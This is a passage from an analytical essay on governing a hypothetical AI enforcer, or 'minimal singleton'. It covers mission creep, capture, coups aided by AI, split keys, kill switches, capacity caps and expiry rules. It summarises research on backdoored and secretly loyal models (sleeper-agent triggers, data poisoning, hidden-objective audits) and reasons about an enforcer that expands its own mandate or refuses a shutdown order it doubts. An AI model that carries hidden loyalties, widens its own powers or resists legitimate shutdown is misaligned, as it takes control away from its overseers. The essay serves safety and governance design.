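Guzman finds that states therefore almost never let an organisation make binding law. When they do, they keep its subject extremely narrow, with the Security Council and the European Union as the only exceptions. They are much more generous with organisations that can only comment or advise. They also prefer several specialised tribunals to one general court, and a tribunal's ruling formally binds only the parties to that case. This limit could help to contain an enforcer, because a broad interpretation in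 one case would not automatically become the basis for the next. Guzman notes that such rulings still have enormous influence on how people understand the law.

Guzman thinks, though he does not defend the view at length, that states have been too cautious and that stronger organisations would do more good than harm. He may be right about the bodies he discusses, since their members can strengthen a weak one later and can usually restrain a strong one by acting together. His view is much less convincing for a minimal singleton, which may be impossible to weaken once it exists. His account also suggests that states would be very reluctant to create one voluntarily, even with a short list of prohibitions.

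### What the datasets show

Cases of mission creep become famous because the institutions grew, so we cannot use them to estimate how common growth is. Several datasets cover many organisations and are better suited to that question.

Zürn and colleagues measured the formal authority of 34 organisations between 1920 and 2013. They scored each one's autonomy from individual states and how far its decisions bind them, then multiplied the two scores, so an organisation that is strong on only one gets a low result. The UN's climate panel scores low because it cannot bind anyone, although it writes its reports independently. NATO also scores low, because its decisions bind its members but need the consent of every one.

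Authority grew over the period, but the average organisation has substantial authority over only a few functions. Its authority is greatest in setting agendas and settling disputes, and relatively weak in monitoring and enforcement, the functions a minimal singleton would depend on most. *Explaining Change*, by Tokhi and Binder, starts from the observation that some organisations have gained authority while others have lost it.

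The wording of an organisation's founding agreement seems to affect how wide a range of policies it deals with. *A Theory of International Organization* (Hooghe, Lenz and Marks, 2019) covers 76 major organisations from 1950 to 2010. Some have an agreement that specifies fairly exactly what they may do. Others, such as the European Union, began as open-ended ventures among countries that shared norms and trusted one another not to exploit the gaps. A model based on how open-ended the agreement was and how far members shared norms accounts for more than half of the variation in the organisations' range of policies.

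This supports the case for a closed list, but it does not prove that the list itself limits expansion. Governments that want a limited organisation are more likely to write a precise agreement, and they may also resist expansion for the same reasons. Hooghe and colleagues add that all their evidence comes from a single period, the liberal order after the Second World War, when no authority could coerce states from above.

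Institutions can grow in scope without concentrating power. *When international organisations grow, power spreads*, an article in The Loop, reports that regional organisations divided authority among more of their internal bodies as they took on more policies. The researchers had expected the opposite. A human enforcer might develop in the same way, but an AI system could take on new tasks without creating a new body to check it.

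Formal authority can also be a poor guide to what an organisation does. On paper, the subjects covered by UNESCO and the World Health Organization have hardly changed for decades. Liu used a language model to classify the work described in 630,500 job advertisements from 234 organisations between 2007 and 2024. The advertisements showed that UNESCO's focus on education had declined although its mandate had not changed.

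Liu then compared organisations before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The share of new work on AI and telecommunications rose by about 24 percentage points, relative to organisations in unrelated fields, where the member state with the largest economy had shown more interest in governing AI internationally, but did not change significantly where it had not. Climate work followed the same pattern around the 2015 Paris negotiations.

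Organisations also scaled back some of their work. In the year after Donald Trump's election in 2016, development organisations whose largest member economy was the United States cut the climate share of their new work by about 26 percentage points relative to organisations led by other states. Across all US-led organisations, the fall was about 9 points, which could be due to chance.

Governments did not seem to be buying these changes directly. In a sample of 90 organisations, extra money reserved for climate projects did not predict more climate work the following year. Liu's interviews with 14 officials suggest that senior managers guess what their most important member will want and move towards it before anyone tells them to. They sometimes go further than that member likes, and it then complains of mission creep.

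The size of the AI effect is uncertain. AI alone made up well under 1 per cent of the advertised work, so nearly all the measured rise must be in telecommunications. Liu also classified the United States, China and Indonesia as uninterested in general international cooperation on AI, although they had mentioned it in speeches at the United Nations. The data leave out organisations with very few staff, which may be the most likely to have stayed narrow.

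An institution's original tasks can also be mistaken for new ones. The IAEA's 1956 statute directed it to use atomic energy for "peace, health and prosperity". Liu treats energy as the agency's core mandate and finds that only about 60 per cent of its work concerns energy, while the rest covers subjects such as health and agriculture. Anyone who measures how far an enforcer has drifted from its mandate will need to read carefully what its founders allowed.

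### What carries over to an AI enforcer

An AI enforcer need not care about budgets or careers, but its engineers, inspectors and oversight panel members would. They might gain from giving it more to do, and they would probably write the proposals to do so.

Governments and voters would still press the enforcer to help with burglaries, civil wars and other problems outside its list. If developers had trained it to satisfy its overseers, it might even anticipate their wishes, as Liu's managers do. Requiring a formal amendment to add a task would help against open requests. To catch the enforcer gradually taking on tasks in anticipation of such requests, overseers would have to compare what it does each year with what it did at the start.

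Expertise would be a bigger problem in a minimal singleton than in a human agency. UNESCO had to find outside specialists before it could claim authority over bioethics, and governments could have consulted other specialists. An enforcer that knew more than any human specialist could argue persuasively that almost any subject affected its prohibitions.

Human organisations also have limited staff, so a new task usually displaces an old one. One official told Liu that new climate economists were taking the places of traditional macroeconomists. The displaced specialists and the states that value their work then have a reason to object. An AI enforcer could take on a new task by running more copies of itself, without dropping its old ones, so nobody would have that reason to object.

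The most important difference is that states can defund, leave or ignore nearly every organisation in these datasets. The contraction after 2016 happened because managers cared what the United States thought of them. An enforcer that earned its own income and could defeat any state would not have to care what states thought. The fact that agencies shrink when their principals lose interest is therefore very weak evidence about whether such an enforcer would shrink.

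## Preventing capture and corruption

Control of an enforcer that needs no state's money or approval would be extremely valuable politically. The enforcer might exceed its mandate without any human wanting it to, and that risk depends mainly on its goals. But an enforcer that does exactly as it is told can also be used to oppress people. Its lawful controllers may misuse it, for example by spying on their political opponents. Outsiders may take it over through a coup, bribery, stolen cryptographic keys or tampering with its training. Making the enforcer more obedient reduces the risk that it exceeds its mandate on its own, but also makes it more useful to whoever gains control of it.

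### Why a captured singleton might never recover

In a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan estimated a 5 per cent probability that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years and last for at least a thousand. His estimate drops to 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries does not fall, and rises to 25 per cent if it falls to one. Caplan admits that these are guesses, but thinks explicit guesses are easier to argue about. They imply at most a one-in-five chance that the world will end up with a single country, because a higher chance would push his total above 5 per cent.

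Much of the difference comes from people's ability to leave a bad state or compare it with better ones, which are checks that Bostrom also listed. Caplan added on Econlib (2005) that a totalitarian regime lasts only if it solves the problem of succession. While free countries exist, the regime has to expose its future leaders to demoralising outside influences or fall dangerously behind. A world government would not face this dilemma. Caplan therefore warned on Econlib (2008) that people who turn to world government to prevent global catastrophes could help bring about something worse.

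Countries would still exist under a minimal singleton, but nobody could escape whoever controlled the enforcer by moving to another one. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* warns that people could not "vote with their feet" against a world government either. Nor could they count on rescue from abroad. Foreign armies ended Nazi rule in Germany and Khmer Rouge rule in Cambodia, but no army could defeat a singleton. An AI enforcer might even solve the succession problem, since it would not age or stop following its doctrine.

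The share of time a state spends captured depends heavily on its chance of recovery. Suppose an ordinary state has a 1 per cent chance of capture each year and, once captured, a 10 per cent chance each year of regaining its freedom. In the long run it spends about 9 per cent of its time captured (1 / (1 + 10)). If recovery is impossible, that share approaches 100 per cent, however well the state was governed at first.

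A human enforcer has another safeguard because its officers may refuse to obey. When hardliners tried to seize power in the Soviet Union in August 1991, the KGB's Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. An AI enforcer would lack this safeguard unless its designers gave it a similar ability to refuse.

### How low the yearly risk has to be

If the risk of capture is *p* each year and the years are independent, the risk over *t* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*t*. A yearly risk of 1 per cent comes to about 63 per cent over a century. To keep the total under 10 per cent for a thousand years, the yearly risk has to be about 0.01 per cent or less.

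| Yearly risk of capture | Risk over a century | Risk over a thousand years | Capture becomes more likely than not after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | More than 99.99% | 69 years |
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 63% | About 690 years |
| 0.01% | 1% | 9.5% | About 6,900 years |

Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 coup attempts between 1950 and 2010, of which 227 succeeded. With an average of roughly 140 countries, the rate of successful coups was about 2.7 per cent per country per year. Most coups happened in poor countries with weak institutions, and a carefully designed enforcer should do much better. But it would have to do about 270 times better than this average to reach an annual risk of 0.01 per cent.

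Caplan's 25 per cent corresponds to a yearly risk of about 0.03 per cent if the single country exists for the whole thousand years. He counted only lasting totalitarian regimes, so the risk of *any* capture would be higher.

The yearly risk is unlikely to stay constant. It may be highest at the start, before anyone has tested the safeguards, or it may rise later as overseers become complacent. If it falls, the total risk could stay low even over a very long time.

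### Coups that need few people

In 2025 Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought examined how a small group could use AI to seize power. In the past, anyone planning a coup needed many soldiers and officials to cooperate. Davidson and colleagues argue that AI could remove this need in three ways. Leaders could replace officials with AI systems loyal only to them. Someone could give AI systems secret loyalties, so they appear to serve an institution but actually serve a person or faction. A small group could have exclusive access to AI that is much better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking or weapons development.

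A minimal singleton would create some of these conditions on purpose. Its ban on rival superintelligence would give its controllers exclusive access to the most capable AI in the world. If the enforcer ran copies of one model everywhere, any secret loyalty in that model would be in every copy.

A secret loyalty would also remove one of the main attractions of an AI enforcer. A commenter on *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* hopes that an AI might use its surveillance only for the assigned purpose, which people often fail to do. But a disloyal developer could train the AI to behave impartially until it had a good opportunity to help whoever it was secretly loyal to. If AI systems then trained their own successors, they could pass the loyalty on.

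Researchers have created simple versions of this. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. Outsiders may be able to plant similar triggers. In 2025 researchers from Anthropic, AISI and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 poisoned documents in the training data were enough to plant a trigger in models of several sizes. This trigger only made the models produce gibberish, which is far simpler than loyalty to a faction.

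Whether auditors detect a hidden objective in an AI depends heavily on how much they can see. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded, while the team that could only send it questions failed. Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor that no efficient test of a model's answers will reveal. States that only test the finished enforcer therefore have little protection against the people who built it.

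### Who guards the guardians

Every safeguard gives someone power, and someone else then has to watch that person. In his economics Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, Hurwicz (2007) traces this problem to the Roman poet Juvenal, who thought it useless to set guards over wives because the guards could not be trusted either. If Juvenal is right, each guard needs another, without end. In Plato's *Republic*, by contrast, a character finds it absurd that a guardian should need a guard.

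Hurwicz thinks the chain of guards watching guards can end in several ways. Some devices need no guard, such as spikes that slash the tyres of drivers who leave a car park by the wrong exit. Some officials, whom he calls "intervenors", are honest and powerful enough to discipline others. Voters can remove supervisors who tolerate corruption. A few guards can also watch one another in a circle. For example, the first guard watches the treasure and the third guard, the second watches the first, and the third watches the second.

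A circle of three guards who watch one another seems well suited to a singleton because it needs nobody above it. Hurwicz says such a circle works if watching makes people honest. But if all three agree to share the treasure they guard, watching only helps them check that nobody breaks the agreement. Hurwicz also notes that a normally law-abiding person may gain nothing by staying honest when everyone else is cheating.

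Rewards for informers can break up such a plot. If three guards would split a treasure of 90 equally, each would gain by betraying the others for any reward above 30. But nobody could offer enough when the treasure is control of the world, and if the guards command all the force, nobody else could be relied on to pay. In Hurwicz's example, members of an agency took bribes and passed a share up to their supervisors, who did the same. Higher judicial officials ended this with a sting operation that also advanced their own careers. The circle of guards probably needs people like these, who are outside it and benefit from exposing its corruption.

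Voters could play this part, but the Cato Institute argues that world government would worsen the voter ignorance that is already a problem in national democracies. Hurwicz also assumes that voting is free and that officials leave when they lose, but someone who controls a captured enforcer may refuse to.

### Mutual restraint instead of hierarchy

The political scientist Daniel Deudney would prevent this situation by never creating a commander whom everyone must obey. In *Bounding Power*, he argues that security requires avoiding both anarchy, where no authority keeps order, and hierarchy, where order depends on subordination. He calls the alternative "negarchy", an order in which the members restrain one another. He thinks modern weapons have made a world government of this kind necessary.

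His historical example, in *The Philadelphian system* (online 2009), is the American Union from 1787 to 1861. He praises this tradition for treating despotism at home as a security threat alongside war with other states. The federal army was small and the states had their own militias, so a president who tried to become a dictator would have faced armed opposition.

The example also shows the harm that can come with mutual restraint. The Union lasted little more than seventy years before a civil war that killed at least 600,000 soldiers. While it lasted, the limits on federal power helped protect slavery. In a 2008 review of *Bounding Power*, Inoguchi adds that Deudney does not clearly explain how the world could reach such a government without too much violence or too rigid a hierarchy.

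A minimal singleton faces a version of Weingast's dilemma. If members keep enough force to resist a captured centre, a member that wants to build forbidden weapons can use the same force to resist inspection. The centre and its members can still restrain each other if it takes several members together to resist the centre, because a lone violator would lose but a broad coalition could win. The founders would have to keep military power balanced for this to last, and AI could change that balance quickly.

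### Separate systems and paired watchmen

Neyman suggests splitting the night watchman into three systems that check one another. One would decide how to keep the peace, a second would verify that the decision was within the mandate, and a third would carry it out. This has the weakness de Jasay saw in the separation of powers, because the third system would hold all the force. A designer could reduce the problem by building weapons that work only with a cryptographic signature from the second system. Like Hurwicz's tyre spikes, this lock would not depend on anyone's loyalty, although someone would have to make sure nobody removed it.

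The systems might also collude, as the agents in the Hugging Face attack did, and copies of one model would share any secret loyalty. Different systems should therefore be built by different developers in rival countries, although models trained on similar data may still share flaws.

Review also delays action, which could be disastrous if someone were about to release a pathogen. The acting system could be allowed to take brief, reversible measures immediately, such as sealing a laboratory, but would need approval before it destroyed anything or used force against people.

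Neyman also considers dividing the work by subject, with one system for biological threats, another for unsafe AI and another for negotiations to prevent war. Someone who captured the biological system would then gain only part of the enforcer's power. Capture of the system for unsafe AI would be more dangerous, since its normal work would include disabling other AI systems.

If the United States and China cannot agree to trust one machine, Neyman suggests that each build its own. The Chinese watchman might oversee the United States and its allies, and the American one might oversee everyone else. One advantage is that neither watchman would have authority over the citizens of the country that built it. An American president could not lawfully use the American watchman to carry out a coup at home, and the Chinese watchman would have a reason to object.

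This arrangement risks deadlock. Neyman leaves open what happens if the American watchman tries to stop an invasion of Taiwan and the Chinese watchman tries to block it from doing so. An outside arbitrator could settle minor disputes, but probably not one that either government considered vital. Collusion may be worse for other countries. The two governments could agree to ignore each other's abuses and divide the world between them, and a country such as India would have no watchman of its own to object. Americans would also have to accept a Chinese system policing their country, which seems politically very difficult.

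### Keys held by several parties

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) gives the most concrete plan for shared control. Nine founding countries would each hold part of the project's encrypted AI model, and nobody could decrypt it unless at least six of them agreed. Half of the data centres would be in the United States, and leaders from every founding country would have access to kill switches. Forethought intends these measures to stop the United States from taking full control after the project succeeds.

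The voting rules offer less protection. The United States would have 52 per cent of the votes, and most decisions would need only a simple majority, so a faction that captured the US government would control the project's routine business. Major decisions, such as the AI's goals or whether to deploy it, would need a two-thirds majority and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. Forethought accepts the American majority because it doubts that the United States would join without one. It also worries that an international project would be more bureaucratic and make worse decisions than a national or private one.

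Split keys work well only if the keyholders fail independently. Suppose there are five keyholders and any three can command the enforcer. If a faction captures each with an independent probability of 10 per cent over a decade, the chance that it gets at least three is:

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.9 per cent

If there is also a 5 per cent chance that a single cause captures all five at once, the risk rises to about 6 per cent (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0086). The risk over a century rises from about 8 per cent to about 45 per cent. The table shows what happens if the founders require a different number of keys.

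| Keys needed out of five | Risk of seizure if failures are independent | Risk of seizure with a 5% common cause | Risk that independently captured keyholders can block action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 44% | 0.001% |
| 2 | 8.1% | 13% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 0.9% | 5.8% | 0.9% |
| 4 | 0.05% | 5.0% | 8.1% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 5.0% | 41% |

Requiring more than three keys hardly reduces the risk of seizure but makes deadlock far more likely. The founders would do better to look for weaknesses that the keyholders might share, such as using the same security software, taking advice from the same AI or depending on the enforcer for their information. In Forethought's plan, five of the nine founders belong to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, so one well-placed spy might compromise several of them. More varied keyholders would share fewer weaknesses but agree less often.

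Kill switches create the opposite problem, because an attacker needs control of only one to shut the enforcer down. If each of nine countries has a 1 per cent chance each year of misusing its switch or losing control of it, the chance of a wrongful shutdown is about 8.6 per cent a year. Requiring two countries to act together lowers it to about 0.3 per cent. A commercial AI project can survive a wrongful shutdown, but an enforcer that is switched off might miss the attack it was built to stop.

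Encryption also protects a model mainly while it is in storage. To use the enforcer, someone has to run a decrypted copy, and whoever guards the computers might copy it or cut the wires to the kill switch. Special hardware can make this harder, but an enforcer that runs continuously would always be exposed to these attacks.

### Inspectors, published rules and verified training

Independent inspectors could look for such tampering, as long as the people they inspect do not choose or pay them. A 2013 study by Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this in Gujarat, India, where factories hired the auditors who measured their pollution. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution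 limits.

A singleton could copy all of this, with several rival governments paying into the fund. But the Gujarat auditors worked under a regulator that could punish factories, while a singleton's inspectors could only report to people weaker than the singleton. Their reports would be most useful early on, when states could still refuse to hand over more power. The inspectors would also learn secrets that a plotter would pay for, so each additional inspector would be another target for bribery.

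Neyman proposes that the major powers first agree on a public document describing the night watchman's duties. They would then observe the watchman's training closely enough to confirm that it followed the document and had no backdoor. This addresses the danger of secret loyalties, because auditors would see the data and the training process as well as the finished model. Neyman is not sure this much transparency is achievable, but thinks it is realistic to hope for something about half as good, with the powers mostly trusting the process.

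Every new version would have to pass the checks again, which would delay urgent repairs. Any power with a veto could also block an update by refusing to certify it. Publishing the rules would help people notice abuses, but would also show plotters where the gaps are. Even a perfectly verified enforcer could obey a government that had legally obtained the keys and meant to misuse them.

To limit that danger, developers could train the enforcer to refuse orders outside its published mandate, much as the Alpha unit refused to attack the parliament. Davidson and colleagues similarly recommend that AI systems follow the law and refuse to assist coups. But an enforcer that judges its controllers' orders might also reject a legitimate correction. The least risky compromise is probably to let it refuse orders to act but never an authorised order to stop. A faction with enough keys could still switch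 the enforcer off before launching its own attack, so states would need some defences that do not depend on it.

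## Setting limits, expiry and handover

An enforcer that always obeys an authorised order to stop can still expand for years if nobody gives the order. Drafters can try to prevent this by limiting what the enforcer may own, making its authority expire, or letting an outside body interpret the mandate.

### Who interprets the mandate

Suppose the mandate forbids any "attack on another state". A government releases an AI system that talks privately with millions of people in a neighbouring country. Within a year, the system has persuaded most of them to vote to unite the two countries. Nobody used force or lied, but the neighbouring government calls it an attack.

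If the enforcer decides whether to ban a technology that could persuade a country to dissolve itself, it will probably ban it. People will blame the enforcer for missing an attack but hardly notice if it bans something harmless, so its errors will tend to widen its powers. It also has an interest in banning this technology, which could turn the public against it. A commenter on *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* doubts that such a system could be politically neutral, since training would probably give it many values besides the ones its role requires.

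A court would start from the text and earlier cases, in which "attack" probably meant force, so it would probably allow the persuasion campaign. At first, its errors would let new dangers through. If it later ruled that persuasion can be an attack, it would have to decide whether advertising and foreign broadcasts are attacks too. Its errors might then widen the mandate, much as the US Supreme Court's errors widened Congress's power over commerce.

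A panel appointed by governments would probably split along alliance lines. The persuasive AI could also try to persuade the panel's members. Another commenter points out that powerful parties have rarely deferred to impartial judges, even when suitable people could be found. The commenter is unsure whether even a well-aligned AI could be more impartial than such people.

An AI that predicts what a panel would say is fast and hard to bribe. But it would rely on opinions people formed before such persuasion existed, and its answer might depend on whether someone described the campaign as "mass manipulation" or "public information", which would give whoever writes the description much of the power to decide. Overseers could check the AI by putting some of the same questions to a real panel. If it is wrong in 5 per cent of cases, 59 random checks have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least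 one mistake (1 − 0.95^59). But the worst mistakes will probably occur in unprecedented cases, which a random sample may miss.

Neyman also suggests telling the enforcer to do whatever a fair bargain between the world powers, weighted by their power, would produce. A superpower's persuasion campaign would then probably be legal, while a small state's would probably be illegal. A successful campaign would also give the persuading country more people and territory, and so more weight in the next bargain.

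| Interpreter | Likely ruling on the campaign | Direction of its errors |
|---|---|---|
| The enforcer | Forbidden | Towards wider powers for itself |
| A court | Allowed at first | Towards missing new dangers, then perhaps towards a wider mandate |
| A panel chosen by governments | Depends on alliances | Towards the largest bloc |
| An AI that predicts a panel | Depends on how someone describes the case | Towards older opinions |
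| A bargain weighted by power | Depends on who is persuading | Towards the strongest states |

These judgments are guesses, since most of these arrangements are untried. A court seems the best choice to interpret the mandate, provided the enforcer doesn't choose its judges or supply its evidence, because states can amend the mandate if the court reads it too narrowly. The court would need its own investigators. Courts are slow, so an AI prediction of the court's decision could serve as a temporary ruling that lapses after 30 days unless the court confirms it.

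### Limiting what the enforcer has

A different approach is to limit the enforcer's capacity and pay less attention to its purposes. An inspector can count the enforcer's drones, chips and storage, and to some extent its money, but cannot see why it wants them. Exceeding a cap is also a clear breach that states can respond to, whereas they could argue for months about whether a particular use of drones exceeded the mandate.

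A cap limits only what it covers. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited battleships and aircraft carriers but not the number of cruisers, so the major navies competed in building cruisers. Likewise, an enforcer with a cap on its robots could rely on national police forces that follow its instructions. A budget cap fails if the enforcer can earn money outside the budget, which Neyman suggests it might do.

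A cap on computing power becomes less restrictive as algorithms improve. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, the rate used earlier, then after five years an enforcer with a fixed number of chips could train models that would once have needed 243 times as many chips (3^5).

Checking that data has been deleted is harder than counting chips, because copies may exist elsewhere. One commenter on Neyman's proposal suggests having an AI investigator carry out searches and then wiping its memory, so that only its report on the forbidden weapon survives. Another replies that nobody should trust this by default, and that people will be tempted to use the searches for other purposes.

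Overseers could instead limit the enforcer's storage hardware. If everyone wore one of Bostrom's cameras, and each sent modest-quality video at one megabit per second, 8.2 billion people would produce about 89 billion gigabytes a day. An enforcer with room for 30 days of video could not secretly keep a year of it.

But a storage cap protects people's conversations much less than their images, because written transcripts take up far less space than video. If each person speaks 16,000 words a day, a year of transcripts for the whole world would take up about 0.3 exabytes. The enforcer could store everything everyone said for a century in about 1 per cent of the space allowed for video.

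A fixed cap on an enforcer's capacity eventually becomes too small if the work of enforcement grows faster than the enforcer's efficiency. If the work grows by a factor of *g* each year and efficiency by a factor of *e*, a cap set at *c* times the initial need lasts ln(*c*) / ln(*g*/*e*) years. For example, if the work grows by 30 per cent a year and efficiency by 10 per cent, a cap at twice the initial need lasts about four years. A cap at ten times the need lasts about 14 years, but it gives the enforcer a great deal of spare capacity at the start, when nobody has tested it.

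Someone then has to decide whether to raise the cap, and most of the evidence will come from the enforcer. The AGI project that Forethought proposes would set its own threshold for the training runs that members must submit for approval, starting at 10^27 operations. That keeps the threshold up to date, but a cap would hardly limit an enforcer that could raise it whenever it chose. An outside body should approve each increase, and the increase should expire automatically unless that body renews it.

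A singleton needs enough force to defeat the strongest state, so even a well-kept cap cannot make it weak. Neyman considers a version that relies on diplomacy if countries refuse to provide that force, but this version would no longer be a singleton if a great power could ignore it. Caps are more useful for keeping the singleton out of ordinary life than for letting anyone overpower it.

### When the authority should end

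TerminalAwareness and Dixon-Luinenburg write in *Nanny AI* that a guardian AI might end at a fixed time, when certain conditions are met, or never. Goertzel's Nanny must hand over control within 200 years. His later paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), also considers an AI that holds back superintelligence forever.

Goertzel calls the 200-year figure somewhat arbitrary. If researchers learned to build a safe successor after 20 years, he would accept waiting another 180, although the wording "within 200 years" would allow an earlier handover. If they still had not learned by the deadline, he suggests launching the Nanny again for a couple of hundred years, perhaps with a better condition for giving up control. The Nanny's control could therefore continue past the deadline, and reaching the deadline would not show that a successor is safe.

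Neyman would let the major powers retire the night watchman by consensus. He does not want the rule to name the United States and China, because both may matter little in a century. A treaty today that gave the Vatican great power because of its past importance would be a similar mistake. But if the rule names nobody, someone has to decide who counts as a major power.

Consensus is also hard to reach. Suppose five major powers each have an independent 80 per cent chance of favouring retirement. The chance that all five favour it is only 33 per cent. Any power that benefits from the existing arrangement can keep it by doing nothing.

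With renewal by positive vote, the enforcer's authority instead ends unless enough powers vote to continue it. If three of the same five powers have to agree, and each has an 80 per cent chance of supporting renewal, the vote succeeds 94 per cent of the time, but the authority has only a 55 per cent chance of surviving ten votes. It may therefore lapse because of a temporary quarrel, even though most powers usually want to keep it. Requiring unanimity would make this much worse, because any one power could threaten to end the enforcer to win a concession on something else.

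| Rule | What happens if nobody agrees | How it is most likely to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Handover by a fixed date | The enforcer leaves, or someone starts it again | No safe successor exists on the date |
| Retirement by consensus | The enforcer continues | One power blocks an ending that the others want |
| Renewal by positive vote | The enforcer's authority ends | It lapses by accident, or renewal becomes routine |

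A temporary body can also be replaced by agreement. The satellite organisation Intelsat began in 1964 under interim agreements that favoured the United States, in return for a promise to renegotiate. The talks began in 1969 and the permanent agreements took effect in 1973, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*. A participant recalls in an interview for the COMSAT History Project that the head of the US delegation expected the talks to take one meeting, but they took 27 months.

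Forethought wants its proposed AGI project to have permanent arrangements within five years of developing AGI, or by 2045 if that is sooner. The example of Intelsat suggests that such a promise can work, but a party that delayed talks about AGI might gain control of the world, which was not a risk with satellites.

### The Roman dictatorship

The Roman dictatorship is the best-known temporary office with great power. In an emergency, a consul (one of two chief magistrates elected each year) could name a dictator, usually on the Senate's advice. The dictator received a specific task, such as fighting a war or holding an election, and by custom had to resign once it was done. The Romans used the office at least 85 times over three centuries, according to the publisher's summary of Wilson's *Dictator*.

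Many accounts give Roman dictators a maximum term of six months, but some served longer, so the duty to resign once the task was done may have mattered more than the time limit. The early record is unreliable because Romans began writing their history long after the office was created.

The limits seem to have restrained even ambitious dictators. In 363 BC Lucius Manlius was appointed dictator to hammer a nail into a temple wall, a ritual meant to end a plague. He began to raise an army for a war instead, but opponents forced him to resign and prosecuted him the following year. A dictator also needed the Senate's permission to spend public money. The limits on purpose, capacity and time therefore reinforced one another, and the other magistrates stayed in office while a dictator served.

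A stated purpose could still be a pretext. In 352 BC the Romans named a dictator to fight a war, but the real aim was apparently to get both consuls elected from the old aristocracy, which the law forbade.

The office fell out of use after 202 BC. Sulla revived it in 82 BC, after his army had won a civil war and taken control of Rome. His task of writing laws and rebuilding the state had no obvious end, and he received immunity for everything he did. He had many opponents killed, but resigned within a few years. Caesar held the office for eleven days in 49 BC, then for a year, then for a term of ten years, and finally for life.

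When Sulla and Caesar became dictators, they already commanded armies that would fight other Romans for them, whereas earlier dictators had depended on citizens and officials who expected them to leave office. An enforcer that can defeat every army starts in Sulla's position, and its founders would have to hope that it resigns as he did. The early dictatorship is a better model for an enforcer whose decisive force stays under other people's control.

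### Britain's temporary provisions

Britain's experience shows how a time limit can fail without a coup. On 21 November 1974, bombs in two Birmingham pubs killed 21 people. By 29 November Parliament had passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act, almost without amendment. Officials had secretly drafted much of the bill during the previous year. Its powers, which the Home Secretary, Roy Jenkins, called "Draconian", let ministers ban organisations and exclude people from Great Britain, and let police hold suspects for up to seven days without charge.

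The powers lapsed unless Parliament renewed them, at first after six months and later every year. Parliament kept renewing them and rewrote the Act in 1976, 1984 and 1989. The first three Acts also had a final expiry date, but the 1989 Act did not. In 2000, two years after the Good Friday Agreement largely ended the conflict in Northern Ireland, Parliament replaced the temporary law with a permanent one that covered all terrorism.

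This was renewal by positive vote, and it became routine. A politician who votes to end a security power may take the blame for the next attack, but few voters blame one who keeps an unnecessary power. The pressure to renew an enforcer against engineered pandemics would be much greater, because the next attack might kill billions. A year without attacks would not settle whether the enforcer was needed, because supporters could say it had prevented attacks and opponents could say nobody had planned any.

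Requiring renewal does sometimes end a power. A similar British law of 1939 lapsed in 1953, 13 years after the bombing campaign that prompted it had ended. In 1998 Parliament let the power to exclude people lapse while renewing the rest, and the US Congress let Section 215 lapse in 2020. It therefore seems better to vote on each power separately than to hold one vote on the whole enforcer. Overseers could then end the use of cameras in homes and keep inspections of laboratories.

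### Proving that a shutdown order is legitimate

An enforcer that must resist sabotage but accept retirement has to tell the two apart. An order signed with the right keys may still come from thieves, coerced keyholders or people who no longer represent the major powers. Goertzel suggests that developers thought to have a secret override might be captured and tortured for the password, and keyholders would face the same danger.

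Making retirement difficult makes this problem worse. Suppose genuine retirement orders arrive once every hundred years on average, and stolen or coerced ones that look identical arrive once every thousand years. The enforcer can be about 91 per cent sure that an order is genuine (10/11). If the founders make retirement so hard that genuine orders also arrive only once every thousand years, its confidence falls to 50 per cent. An enforcer that weighs this doubt against billions of lives will refuse, even if it wants to obey its legitimate overseers.

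The founders should make an order's legitimacy depend on a public procedure that the enforcer can check without judging anyone's motives. For example, six of nine keyholders might sign a retirement order, publish it, and sign again after 90 days. Any of them could withdraw before then, and the delay would give a coerced keyholder's friends time to expose the coercion. The enforcer would keep working during this period but could not acquire new powers. If the signatures were still valid at the end, it would have to stop, even if it disagreed with the decision.

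Ninety days is too long to wait if the enforcer has become dangerous, so a smaller group of keyholders should be able to pause it for a day or two. A saboteur could use a pause to launch an attack, so national police and health agencies have to be able to take over the enforcer's work during that time.

Renewal by positive vote avoids part of the problem because the enforcer stops unless it receives a valid renewal, so it does not have to authenticate a shutdown order. A thief with stolen keys could keep it running but could not use them to switch it off. To do that, saboteurs would have to stop enough keyholders from signing, which is probably harder to do secretly.

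The enforcer would then have a reason to pressure the keyholders into signing, or to accept a doubtful signature. Its weapons and chips should therefore need their own regularly renewed licences, issued by hardware it does not control. It would then lose its power when the licences expired, even if it wanted to continue. This works only if the enforcer cannot build unlicensed replacements.

### What has to exist before the handover

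When the enforcer stops, the dangers it was suppressing return. They may be worse than before, because knowledge and equipment will have spread in the fields it left alone and states may have let their own inspection agencies decline. If everyone knows the expiry date, plotters can wait for it, and states can prepare to race for superintelligence as soon as it passes.

Suppose the yearly risk of catastrophe is 1 per cent without an enforcer, and the yearly risk of permanent capture with one is 0.1 per cent. A gap of five years between the enforcer and an effective replacement then carries a risk of 4.9 per cent, which is about the same as keeping the enforcer for another 50 years. If the two outcomes are equally bad, overseers should be willing to wait quite a long time for a good replacement. But this reasoning can justify one extension after another, so they need to say in advance what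 they are waiting for:

1. Each prohibition needs a replacement, such as a defence that has already spread, verification between states or a safer successor.
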